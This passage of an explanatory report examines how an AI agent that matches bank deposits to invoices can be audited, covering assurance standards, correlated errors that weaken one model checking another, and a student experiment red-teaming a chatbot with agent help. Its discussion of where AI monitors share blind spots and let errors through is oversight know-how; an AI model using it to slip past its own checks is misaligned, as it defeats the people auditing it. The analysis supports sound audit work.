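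| An outside firm does the same | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| A regulator's appointee does the same but relies on the provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from values they assumed, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found. With those values, the internal audit in the second row finds and reports 5.9% of the two kinds of fault that leave a trace in the provider's logs, but other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out false alarms and the auditors' own detection work, so it doesn't cover an accountant who re-performs matches from bank statements.

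Nobody has tested the protocol on a real agent. The only outside application came from Certisyn, a company that graded its own verification records, and its author accepts that a self-applied grade is only a claim. The exercise still showed that a record can be incomplete even when its signature is valid. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public addresses because its software might have read only part of their content. The protocol now requires each important record to state what it covers.

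The three separate grades are more useful than the overall one. The internal audit with different AI and strong records falls short of the suggested minimum grades of 2, 2, 2 for high-risk systems, but it does better in the model than an audit that just meets them (51.6% against 45.8%). This suggests that the distributor's internal audit could gain a lot from different tools and better records, even if it can't change whom it reports to.

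### Checking one model with another

COSO suggests in its 2026 guidance that companies can use generative AI to govern generative AI, for instance by cross-checking outputs across independent models. Two models from different vendors with separate tools would reach grade 2 for shared components. But models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, one model checking another may therefore have fewer errors to catch but be less independent.

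*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports another test, in which nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, *n* checkers with an average correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

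People disagreed about many of Kohli's items, so some of the errors are matters of opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Using a different type of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

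Suppose the distributor has a second model check all 9,200 automatic postings, and each model is wrong 1% of the time. The share on which both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about one posting a month. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the number would be about 37. If the models chose the same wrong match in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' study, about 22 errors would pass the cross-check, more than the 18 the controller's limit allows.

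The cross-check would still be worthwhile. It would expose about 70 of the 92 errors by sending about 126 disagreements to the accountants. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation on bank reconciliations.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives qualified support for using a different model to find errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the model that wrote the items found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's leading model raised the figure to 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model.

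The distributor can measure the overlap itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends collecting the agent's own mistakes on cases with known answers and running the checker on each one twice. If the checker keeps accepting the same mistakes, more runs won't help, and the distributor should switch to a different model family, outside evidence or ordinary software. A fixed program that compares the paying bank account with the customer's record shares no model with the agent, though it can't interpret a vague payment note.

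COSO's suggestion is therefore a poor way to prove that matches are right. Even if two models agree, the auditor still needs evidence from outside both.

### Audit firms' own agents

Audit firms face the same problem with the agents they use in their own work. EY (2026) is building agents based on Microsoft technology into the platform that its 130,000 assurance staff use for 160,000 audits. It expects AI to support all audit activities from start to finish by 2028, with people still responsible for judgment. A common platform makes it easier to apply one method everywhere, but a single blind spot could affect thousands of audits. If the distributor's agent also ran on Microsoft's cloud, sharing the cloud alone would still allow grade 2 for shared components, but sharing a model would not.

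Audit firms were slow to measure how earlier tools affected their work. A 2025 FRC review of the six largest UK firms, cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality and only one had any indicators for it. KPMG's FTSE 250 trial improved on this because it ran alongside the normal audit.

Agents have also begun to assess internal audit departments. Professional standards require these departments to have a quality assessment every five years. Chartered IIA's *Quality Services evolved* describes a cheaper option, where the department assesses itself and an outsider validates the result. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reports that Cherry Hill, a US advisory firm, now offers external assessments by a team of mostly AI agents. In July, the firm had launched a team of 19 agents for internal audit work,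 with experienced practitioners leading every engagement (Cherry Hill Advisory, 2026).

An outside firm would get grade 2 for control. But if the internal audit department and the assessor use agents built on the same model, both might overlook a bank account missing from the department's tests. The department should ask which model the assessor uses and how many of the files a person will read.

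### An experiment with 71 student auditors

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, measured how AI help changed the work of people testing an AI system. The 71 participants were students on one course at a US university, and most had no experience of this kind of testing. They tested a shopping chatbot for unsafe or misleading answers and did not audit accounts. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with three agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. About half the students had the agents first.

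The average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. The students also tried more types of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. Even the attacks they wrote themselves worked more often when the agents were available, perhaps because the students had learned from the agents' suggestions.

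However, the students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded, and when they had AI help they could see an agent's opinion, so some of the improvement may come from more generous scoring. No independent reviewer checked the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

The students relied heavily on the agents' written work. They agreed with the flagging agent's label for 96% of the failures it reported, and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. One said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". They didn't accept everything, though. The agent flagged failures in 275 of 310 attempts, but the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. The agents and the chatbot all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so any shared blind spots would have been hard to notice.

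Professional auditors would probably edit more carefully than students who had 12 minutes and faced no liability. But the experiment suggests that AI can help most in finding things to test, and that a signature on an AI-drafted report is weak evidence that the signer has thought about its contents.

### What an assurance report can attest

In an assurance report, an independent practitioner judges something that another party is responsible for (the subject matter) against benchmarks (the criteria) and gives a conclusion. A practitioner can't properly attest that "the reconciliation agent is trustworthy" because the claim includes no criteria. "No more than 0.2% of the agent's automatic postings in 2026 were wrong" does include them, provided the report also defines a wrong posting.

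The conclusion also depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state a positive conclusion, for example that a control was effective. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, mostly asking questions and analysing figures, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. For the reconciliation agent, a limited assurance engagement might consist of interviewing the controller and reviewing the monthly error counts. A reasonable assurance engagement would also require re-performing matches and testing access to the settings. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage, such as 95% confidence.

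| Document | Subject matter | Criteria | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICFR opinion | The company's controls over financial reporting as a whole, at year-end | Usually COSO's 2013 framework | Reasonable assurance that the controls were effective, or an adverse opinion |
| SOC 1 report | A service provider's controls that matter to its customers' accounts | Control objectives that the provider sets out | Reasonable assurance on design at a date (Type 1), or on design and operation over a period (Type 2) |
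| IDW PS 861 report | One AI system and the measures around it | Legal and ethical requirements, traceability, IT security and performance | Reasonable assurance on design, or on design and operation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system for AI | The requirements of the ISO standard | The management system conforms, within a stated scope |

An **ICFR opinion** doesn't cover the agent separately. The distributor could get a clean opinion despite a poor agent if another control reliably caught the agent's errors. A material weakness in how the distributor counts stock could lead to an adverse opinion even if the agent worked perfectly. A reader learns about the agent only if the distributor discloses a material weakness that involves it.

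If the distributor rents its agent, the vendor's SOC 1 report can show whether the vendor controlled access and tested its updates. A Type 2 report is more useful because it lists the auditor's tests and their results. But the report's conclusions depend on customers running certain controls themselves, such as approving changes to the posting threshold. The vendor can also exclude its own suppliers from the report, which may include the company that runs the underlying model. A clean report could then omit the component most likely to cause a wrong match. SOC 2 reports have similar limits but mainly address security and related matters, not customers' financial reporting.

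A report under IDW PS 861 comes closest to an assessment of one agent, because its subject is the system itself. It can cover performance, but its value depends on the performance the company claims. If management describes the agent as "highly accurate" without setting an error limit, the practitioner has little to test. The conclusion also applies only to the versions and period examined, so it provides little assurance about a model the vendor installs a month later.

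An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the finance department, so readers have to check its stated scope. ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certification bodies, requires impartiality, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not address shared components or who could have altered the evidence.

### A sound management system with wrong postings

Suppose the distributor gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has an AI policy, a risk assessment and a named owner for the agent. It has set the 0.2% error limit, approves changes properly and checks 60 automatic postings every month. The certification auditor inspects the records and finds that staff have followed every procedure.

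The agent could still be getting 1% of its automatic postings wrong, five times the controller's limit, and the monthly check would almost never flag it. Staff follow the procedure and record that they found no problem. The certificate may be justified, but it doesn't show that the postings are right.

A good certification auditor might notice that a sample of 60 is too small to support a limit of 0.2%, since the standard also expects a company to use valid monitoring methods. The distributor could then improve its check and keep the certificate while it worked on the agent's accuracy. That is reasonable for a management standard, which is meant to help organisations find and correct problems, but the certificate doesn't show whether last month's deposits went to the right invoices.

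The distributor could commission a report on the postings themselves. The subject matter would be every automatic posting from January to December by the named versions of the agent. The criteria would be the posting policy, the 0.2% error limit and the $20,000 monthly limit on the value of errors. The practitioner might test about 1,500 postings against customers' records and statements from the bank, and trace deposits from the bank's list to the postings to find any that the agent dropped. Even this report could not provide assurance that the agent would resist next year's attacks or handle a change in how customers pay.

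### Whether audit firms should be the ones to assure AI

Audit firms have a good case for doing this work. They already test controls, weigh evidence and document their reasons. Their staff must follow independence rules, and the firms can be sued over a bad report. An auditor who knows the distributor's accounts can also judge whether a wrong posting matters, which a specialist in language models may be unable to do.

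The main doubt about accountants' competence is that they are not machine-learning engineers. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) conclude that, at the most advanced AI developers, auditing a model's own behaviour requires scarce specialists and the results go out of date quickly. Skills from ordinary IT and security audits transfer much better to the systems around the model, such as access controls and logs.

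This division favours audit firms in the distributor's case. Whether $6,130 pays for two invoices less a fee is an accounting question, and auditors know how to test who has access to a threshold. They need outside help with prompt injection, as they do with pension liabilities, which they use actuaries to assess. They would be a poor choice to certify the underlying model as safe for every use.

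The company pays the firm that judges it, which limits the firm to grade 2 for control. EY announced its own audit agents and its AI assurance services for audit and non-audit clients in the same press release, so it has a commercial interest in both the use of AI and the demand for reports on it. Firms also help shape the criteria. One of the five people who wrote COSO's 2026 guidance works for EY, although the guidance includes a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the firm's.

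Company-paid audits have always had this conflict. Regulators inspect audit firms more closely than other consultants, but a voluntary report on an agent may get much less scrutiny than an audit of the accounts. A regulator or insurer could appoint the assurer instead. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, that change adds only 8.6 percentage points to the worst case if the outside firm already uses different AI and strong records. They acknowledge that such arrangements barely exist.

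Any assurer may struggle to get access. Gomez and colleagues point out that giving auditors more technical information improves assurance but increases the risk of leaks. They suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or using a clean room, a controlled setting where auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it away. These arrangements may work for a large AI developer that commissions its own audit, but a distributor that rents one agent has little power to demand them from its vendor.

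The distributor can still give an auditor its postings, settings and logs, and a copy of the agent to test. With these, the auditor can establish whether the postings were right during the year, even if nobody outside the vendor can examine the model. The auditor can't use them to find out why an update made the agent worse, or whether the auditor's own agent uses the same model. The distributor could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to name the model, give notice of updates and answer an auditor's questions. It is most likely to get those terms before it signs.
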